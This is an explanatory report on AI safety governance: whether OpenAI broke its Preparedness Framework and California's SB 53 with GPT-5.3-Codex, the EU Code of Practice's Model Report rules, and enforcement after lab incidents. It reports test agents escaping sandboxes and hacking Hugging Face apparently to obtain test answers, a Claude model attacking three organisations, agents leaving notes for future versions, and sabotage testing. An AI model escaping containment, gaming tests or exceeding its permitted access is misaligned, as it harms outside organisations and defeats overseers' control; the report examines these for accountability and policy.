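OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, a first for any OpenAI launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but said it could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model in this area as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promised to halt further development at Critical, the only higher level, until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

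The framework's main table has columns for the ability that triggers each rating, the harm that could follow and what OpenAI will do about it. For High cybersecurity, the last column includes safeguards against misuse, which stop outsiders from using the model to hack, and safeguards against misalignment, which protect OpenAI in case the model deceives staff, sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company.

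OpenAI put many safeguards against misuse in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, including training to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks for heavy users of its hacking abilities. The Midas Project objected to the lack of safeguards against misalignment. The framework's entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and this requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model by OpenAI's own staff.

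OpenAI had anticipated the problem and wrote near the end of the card, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". The wording could be read to require these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity and used internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

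*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 10 February, reported the Midas Project's reply. The group said OpenAI appeared to have skipped the required safeguards and could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

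### Two readings of one table

The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support. It calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each should address a harm in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI lists two harms for High cybersecurity. The first is that criminals could scale up their attacks, which the misuse safeguards address. The second is that a model could slip past OpenAI's own controls, which OpenAI introduces with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If a model can't work alone for long, the second harm doesn't arise and the misalignment safeguards have nothing to prevent.

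A separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still studying gives this reading some support. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is also rated High in any area, which pairs the two conditions the way OpenAI says it intended.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to OpenAI's wording. The condition about autonomy appears in the column on harms but not in the column on safeguards, where OpenAI did write other conditions. Misuse safeguards are for "external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". If OpenAI had meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy as well, it could have said so in that column.

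The framework's appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI. In it, the company lists five claims it could use to show it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and says that one or more may be enough. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would demonstrate with tests of long-range autonomy. The appendix therefore treats a model's inability to work alone as a way to meet the requirement, whereas in February OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement did not apply. If OpenAI's February reading were right, the first claim would be almost useless, because only models already judged autonomous would need to make it.

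A company that claims to meet the requirement has to set out its evidence in a Safeguards Report for review by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, while a company that says the requirement doesn't apply can skip that step. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, though, so the point isn't conclusive.

Outsiders had interpreted the passage before anyone had a stake in it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, says that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. It also says that cybersecurity is the only category that does this. The passage therefore looked fairly clear to a careful reader, though not beyond doubt.

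Critics in February were less cautious. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53 as Encode Justice, so he isn't a neutral reader. Nolan reported that Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," Calvin added. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and said he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI might be in the clear.

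The Midas Project has the better case on the text alone. OpenAI's account of what it meant to write is believable, but it doesn't match what the company published.

### Could the model work alone?

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company needs grounds for saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

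A proxy evaluation is a stand-in for a test that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, although it had said in April 2025 that it would work on measuring such abilities. The one proxy it named was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on the current version, against 64 percent for its predecessor and 65.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day. OpenAI didn't say in the card what score would have counted as autonomous, so a reader cannot tell why this result was reassuring.

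The other evidence in the card points both ways:

- **For OpenAI:** Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests the model often gave up or asked for hints, against instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue.
- **For the critics:** In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
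- **For the critics:** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, found that the model kept making progress on difficult security work after "tens of hours of analysis".

Apollo Research, which also tested the model, warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that "rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. But Apollo's tests were short tasks in which it told the model to commit sabotage, so they provide little evidence about long stretches of independent work.

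None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but the evidence falls well short of ruling it out. A few pages earlier, OpenAI had resolved a similar doubt the other way, rating the model High on hacking because it could not rule out that rating. Mowshowitz argued that the same rule should apply to autonomy, and that OpenAI had therefore broken its framework even on its own interpretation.

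OpenAI could answer that the precaution applies to its formal risk categories, and that autonomy was still only a subject of research. That answer is consistent with the framework, but it means the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI had no established way to detect.

### What a case would need

Under SB 53, a developer can break the law by departing from its published framework. To win a case, the attorney general would have to prove at least four things.

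| What the state would have to show | Evidence for it | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February | Critics treated it as such, and the reply that Nolan reported did not dispute it | OpenAI has since named a different document |
| The framework required the safeguards | The column on safeguards has no condition about autonomy | The column on harms does, and the wording was ambiguous |
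| OpenAI used the model widely inside the company | OpenAI monitored internal use, and said staff used early versions to help build the model | The framework doesn't define "large-scale" |
| The safeguards were missing | OpenAI called its internal monitoring inadequate for a Safeguards Report on this risk | Monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave |

The last row is the worst for OpenAI. The company said in the card that its monitoring checked the model's actions only after they happened, so it could not prevent harm in the way such a report would require.

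OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would help it more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and OpenAI disclosed its interpretation openly. That excuse does not obviously cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since companies write their own plans. Mowshowitz doubted the penalty would matter, and wrote that he wouldn't delay a release by a day to avoid a few million dollars in fines. He saw more value in being able to say simply that a company had broken the law. He also saw a drawback, because the state would be punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being candid about missing them.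 The evidence for three of the four rows does come mostly from OpenAI's own publications.

### The attorney general's response

When Nolan asked about the allegation, the attorney general's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety. It would not comment on any investigation or say whether one existed. Fortune changed its headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

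The Midas Project appears to have made a public allegation without filing a formal complaint. Neither of Nolan's two articles on the dispute mentions a filing with the attorney general. The office can investigate without one, but a filing, unlike a quotation in a magazine, would have created a dated record that officials had received the argument.

A week later Bonta told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). A prosecutor would need that kind of expertise to judge whether a model can work alone.

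Bonta's examples, however, were sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, over which his office had already sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and chatbots that discuss sex or suicide with young people. He said the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, which followed from his office's role in overseeing the company's restructuring in 2025. Reuters did not report any remark about GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53, so no link has been shown between the programme and the Midas Project's allegation.

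### A second framework

On 28 May, less than four months after the dispute, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company states in the new document that this is now its framework under California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues as OpenAI's own approach, including where the company does more than the law requires.

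The new framework would be harder to use in the way the Midas Project used the old one. Its cybersecurity tiers repeat the old thresholds almost word for word, but the new table gives examples of what a model might do where the old one listed safeguards. OpenAI says in general terms that it will apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for losing control of a model as "exploratory".

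OpenAI can't use the new document to excuse anything it did in February. But the document weakens later complaints, because departing from the Preparedness Framework alone no longer clearly means departing from the framework that SB 53 enforces. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but by July she was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary, without explaining the change.

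The announcement does not mention the Midas Project, and OpenAI had another reason to write such a document, since the EU's Code of Practice also calls for one. Still, a company whose wording has just been quoted against it has an incentive to publish something less specific for legal purposes.

### The incident in July

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one, with some of their usual safety filters switched off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

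The Midas Project immediately renewed its argument. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), published on 25 July, Johnston recalled the February warning. OpenAI had replied then that its model could not work alone for long. Johnston said the model that broke into Hugging Face plainly could, "so where are the safeguards now".

The point is a good one, but only for OpenAI's newer models. The agents in July ran on those models, so their behaviour doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. It does remove OpenAI's excuse for the newer models, because both of the company's own conditions for misalignment safeguards seemed to hold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and the agents had worked unsupervised for days.

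Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models might have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, but noted that the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which the break-in may not have shown. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

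Within a month, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous hacking, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported this in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, along with the company's request that California extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing. The pause came much closer to what the critics wanted than anything OpenAI had done in February, but the break-in alone is enough to explain it.

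### Two letters in a week

On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. California's attorney general did not sign the letter, which was published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) and draws on news reports from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and on the companies' statements about the break-in. The signatories said OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve 11 categories of records and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking.

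The attorneys general never mention a system card or the Preparedness Framework, so their letter shows no link to the February dispute. They argue that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", citing press accounts of earlier tests in which agents left notes for later versions of themselves. It may have helped their argument to add that a watchdog had publicly questioned the company's protections against its own models five months before the break-in. One of their categories, complaints about additional safeguards for model testing, is broad enough to include any internal discussion of that warning.

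The House members wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. All 29 were Democrats, among them Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. They asked 23 questions, most about the break-in, and gave the company two weeks to answer. They asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident (question 6). They also asked how it had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework and whether the matching safeguards had been in place (question 11).

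Question 22 concerns a release in February, before the break-in. The members write that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which they describe but do not name, without the "misalignment safeguards prescribed by its Preparedness Framework". Each part of the question had appeared before.

| Point in question 22 | Where it had appeared |
|---|---|
| OpenAI admitted in February that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy | OpenAI's system card; Nolan's February article |
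| It had promised to develop such measurements nearly a year earlier | OpenAI's framework of April 2025; a similar point by Mowshowitz |
| It released a High model without the prescribed safeguards | The Midas Project, in Nolan's February article |
| Its reason was that the model lacked autonomy | OpenAI's system card; Nolan's February article |
| Its models now clearly have autonomy, so what is it doing about the safeguards? | Johnston, in Nolan's July article |

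The members name neither the Midas Project nor Fortune. Their footnotes cite OpenAI, Hugging Face, Politico and Axios, but question 22 has no footnote. An aide could in principle have written the question from OpenAI's two documents, so the link is probable but not documented.

The link is still very probable. An aide looking into a break-in by GPT-5.6 agents had little reason to open the card of an older coding model unless somebody had pointed to it. The members also state as fact that the framework "prescribed" the safeguards, which is the critics' interpretation and one OpenAI rejects. They finish by moving from February's excuse to July's evidence, as Johnston had done in print 16 days earlier. The link could run through Encode or another critic who made the same case, but it almost certainly starts with an outside reading of the card.

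The members improved on the Midas Project's allegation by asking what OpenAI was doing to comply now, when its own interpretation of the framework no longer exempted it. The Midas Project had asked whether OpenAI broke its framework in February, which depends on disputed wording. The members had no power to make the company answer.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

The attorney general of California did have that power, and he used it over the break-in. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity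 incident notices*, the subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported Bonta saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleged that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance, a legal concept much older than any AI law, is conduct that harms the community at large.

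The department's headline and summary present the suit as a response to "cybersecurity incidents" and mention neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's office has not announced an SB 53 case over the February release. The break-in is enough to explain the subpoena and the suit, so neither shows a link to the Midas Project's reading of the card. But the deception charge does overlap with that reading, because a court may have to compare what OpenAI promised about its safeguards with what it did.

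## What does the EU Code of Practice require in a Model Report, and what part did critics play?

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law because both documents it needed were public. In the European Union, the most detailed account of a model's risks is the Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish. Independent experts wrote the rules for the report between late 2024 and July 2025, with feedback from companies and campaigners, but nothing on record links those rules to complaints about system cards. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked other organisations, and they have no shown link to such complaints either.

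### Who has to write one

Of the Code of Practice's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for every maker of a general-purpose model. The rules on Model Reports are in the third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is only for makers of the most advanced models. The AI Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the best models and could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

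The experts who chaired the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it.

Signatories have to assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; humans losing control of the model; large-scale hacking; and "harmful manipulation", which means deceiving or persuading large populations or important decision-makers. California's law doesn't list manipulation. Companies also have to consider whether a model poses other risks on this scale, drawing on examples that include public mental health and discrimination. A company would therefore have to consider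 its chatbot's effect on unhappy teenagers, but could still conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law behind it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro came out four months before the duties began, so they didn't cover its launch.

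### What the AI Office receives

In a Model Report, a company must explain in detail why it judges the risks acceptable, including the margin it left for error, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A company that is unsure whether its model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic was about Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons, must also explain what would overturn its judgement. A system card mostly reports results, and readers often have to work out whether those results justify the release.

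The company must describe how it decided to go ahead and whether input from outsiders, including governments, informed the decision. This requirement is close to paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which PauseAI accused Google of breaking, but under the Code the company gives its answer to officials.

The risk analysis section must include every test result relevant to the risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are valuable because companies choose which examples to print in their system cards. An official reading the samples might see that a model failed a hacking task because it refused to try, which a percentage score can hide.

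Companies must describe their safeguards and the limits of those safeguards, and compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. They must also describe the model's design, training, versions and the principles it is meant to follow, and include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Finally, they must outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and few companies would want their rivals to read those plans.

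The rules on outside evaluators go well beyond California's. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, explain why it chose them, and describe the access and resources it gave them. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that.

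Evaluators also need enough time, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. METR had access to o1-preview for six days in 2024, including a weekend. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but this leaves open how much a company can pay a testing firm before the firm counts as dependent. The European Commission's AI Office has since held a workshop on the subject and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

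A company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and can redact only what national security law requires. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the company must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, which would have been a day late even with this extension.

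Google could not have relied much on the word "experimental" either, because the chapter adopts the AI Act's definitions, under which even a free release can count as making a model available on the market if it happens in the course of business.

After release, a company must update the report if it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or been involved in a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Each update must list the changes and the reasons for them. The Code already required these updates when US senators complained in December 2025 that system cards go out of date, but the updates are meant for the regulator.

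### What the public gets

Signatories promise to publish a summary of each Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The table compares the summary with the full report.

| Subject | What the AI Office gets | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with random samples | A high-level description of the risk assessment |
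| Safeguards | Each safeguard and its limits | A high-level description |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification and what would undermine it | No specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | Available reports, and the access and resources they had | No specific requirement |
| Redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Removals to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information |
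| Deadline | Release day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None |

The summary could contain less about outside testing than California's transparency report, which must cover the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Code also sets no deadline for the summary, so a company could send a thorough report to regulators in Brussels on release day and publish a system card with little detail three weeks later without clearly breaking the Code.

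A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor increases, and the company must foresee no materially different danger. This resembles the freedom to call a release minor, which the senators criticised, but the Code at least sets conditions that an official can check. One of the conditions is weak, however. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose late card started the dispute in Britain, could qualify as a reference model.

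There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report private. A full account of how people got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Companies may also be more open with a regulator that must protect their secrets than with the public, since campaigners can quote published results against them, as William Saunders did with OpenAI's biological tests.

But secrecy leaves most of the checking to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to review their frameworks regularly and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", which is what the Midas Project wanted to establish about OpenAI, but it doesn't require them to publish the review. Pisonero Hernández, in an article for Agence Europe published before the enforcement powers began, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

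Signatories may publish more than the Code requires, and they can deliver a Model Report through a public link. Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, published a system card of more than 200 pages in September 2026, so the Code doesn't appear to have shortened the company's public reporting.

The Code's promise of access for independent evaluators may prove more useful to outsiders than the summary, because evaluators can test claims that a reader of the card has to take on trust. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company chooses its evaluators but must publish its criteria. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

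### Did critics shape the text?

The Commission appointed the chairs about nine months before the final text. The first draft came out in November 2024, the third in March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

The best-known complaints about cards probably came too late to have much influence on the Code. Participants had until 30 March to comment on the third draft, according to the chairs' opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro only five days earlier, and Fortune's article about the missing report appeared on 9 April. The chairs also said that in the third draft they had mainly streamlined the structure, clarified points and added essential details, which suggests that much of the substance was already in earlier drafts. Critics of Google's card could have influenced only the last round of drafting,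 between April and July.

Older complaints, such as those about GPT-4o's late card and hurried testing, came early enough that they could have encouraged the drafters to require companies to report by release day, or to set the guideline of 20 business days for tests. But the chairs credit feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" without naming any submission or mentioning late or thin cards. The recommendations they published with the final text concern staffing, the computing threshold, whistleblower protection and regular updates to the Code.

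The AI Act is enough to explain the Model Report. Legislators had passed it before drafting of the Code began, and it already obliged makers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Code's drafters had to explain how a company could prove it had done so, and a report to the regulator is an obvious way. The grade is therefore "no shown link" for the rules on both outside evaluation and publication. It could change if someone found a submission that cited a poor system card and matched the Code's final wording. Participants commented through a survey that the chairs sent to working group members and observers, so their arguments are probably less well documented in public than testimony in Sacramento or Washington.

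The industry's objections are easier to find. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The chapter is much more detailed than the Act, but a company that thinks a measure goes too far can decline to sign and show compliance another way, as Meta now has to do.

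### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Many of the smaller signatories probably make no model advanced enough to need a Model Report.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) dates the announcement to 31 July. In the same month xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. The company had therefore accepted detailed reporting to a regulator at a time when it was telling the public very little, and the Code lets a company do both.

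Meta refused to sign the Code. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments, is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Both must still obey the AI Act if they offer models in the EU. Signatories gain some legal certainty because the Commission and the AI Board, a body representing EU member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. It thought the chapter might also influence practice outside Europe.

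### The Commission's first questions

Until August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on companies' cooperation, much as the British institute does. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed only in June to let the EU examine Mythos, after months of requests.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to compel answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the scientific panel issues a formal alert, it can evaluate a model directly. Christoph explains that it can appoint panel members to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". Unlike legislators who write letters, the AI Office can therefore punish a company for a bad answer without proving that the model was dangerous.

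The office used the power within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information by 26 August. The chairs had expected far fewer companies, 5 to 15, to write Model Reports. The difference may be because the requests also covered copyright, which concerns every maker of a general-purpose model. Borak connected the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

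Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients of its security requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The office was checking the companies' disclosures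 for gaps, as watchdogs do with system cards, but it could also demand the missing information.

### Incidents, not cards

The investigation began with accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was already in talks with both companies about the incidents.

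The European Commission gives the same origin in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, where it says that its requests to the two companies were about "recent loss-of-control incidents". It asked them about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

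Only Virkkunen's mention of external evaluation resembles the concerns of system card critics, who had pressed Google for months about who tested its models. But the Code already contains detailed rules on outside evaluators, so the office had its own reason to ask about them. No link has been shown between the inquiries and anyone's reading of a system card.

Other outsiders did influence the questions. The Commission says that the scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts it appointed in June, contributed questions to the requests. Virkkunen had met the experts on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, they warned that many incidents might be going unreported. The Commission then asked the companies for all instances, not just those already in the news. The experts may well have suggested that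 question, though the Commission does not specify which questions came from them.

### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as one in service was a stretch. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the law during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

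The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but not whether the Act grants it. The Code, which both companies signed, may provide a better argument. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Their security measures should include sandboxes, which failed in these cases. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

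This is still not conclusive, because the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and cannot extend it. If a court agreed with Scannell that the Act doesn't cover testing, a company that broke the Code's testing rules might not have broken any enforceable rule. California had a similar gap, since SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident either.

The Commission seems ready to test its reading. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the office had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the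 Commission had announced neither an investigation nor a finding against either company.

### Can a critic complain to the AI Office?

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes several reporting channels that the AI Office opened when its powers began. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to report a provider of an AI system that the office supervises. Businesses that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. People who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool.

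A watchdog that reads a system card doesn't fit easily into this arrangement, because it is not a whistleblower and usually builds nothing on the model. It can use the Complaint Tool, but that tool is for complaints about AI *systems*, such as chatbots, while the Model Report is required for the underlying *model*. The office supervises systems whose maker also developed the model, which would include ChatGPT. A watchdog might therefore present a complaint about a model's missing safeguards as a complaint about the product, but the Commission has not announced how it would treat such a complaint.

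The Commission has not cited any complaint, or any letter or question from a member of the European Parliament, as a reason for its inquiries. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that politicians had criticised the Commission, mainly for enforcing the Act slowly and with few resources.

The AI Office keeps everything it receives through the tools confidential. This protects whistleblowers, but it also means that a watchdog's analysis of a system card could lead to a request for information without any public evidence of the link.

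## Why do some critics and lawmakers now want more than published reports?

California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report rely heavily on the developer, which runs many of the tests, writes up the results and sets the thresholds for judging them. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked the US Senate for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. By early December members of Congress had put forward three proposals to have someone other than the developer test the most advanced models. Critics of system cards had been making a similar case for at least a year, but the sponsors mostly point to that summer's hacks and to warnings from experts and AI companies' own staff. None of the three proposals has been shown to result from anyone's reading of a system card.

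### What a published report leaves to the company

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, outsiders argued that OpenAI had thin evidence that the model couldn't work alone, but they couldn't make the company run a better test. They also couldn't stop it from adopting a less specific framework for legal purposes a few months later. SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for departing from its own framework, but not for writing a weak one.

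In November 2025, two months after the governor signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had supported the law, argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". As part of its evidence, the group cited statements by several developers that year that their models posed greater risks of helping people make biological weapons. Companies publish such warnings in their system cards, so candid disclosure was already helping to make the case for stronger rules.

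### The letter to Senate leaders

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate, on 16 September 2026. They said transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The organisations ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and included Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the three sponsors of SB 53, a disclosure law they had helped to pass a year earlier.

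In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories ask Congress to have the government, not the companies, set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They want mandatory independent audits and more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them to customers or their own staff. They also ask Congress to let states go further than any federal law.

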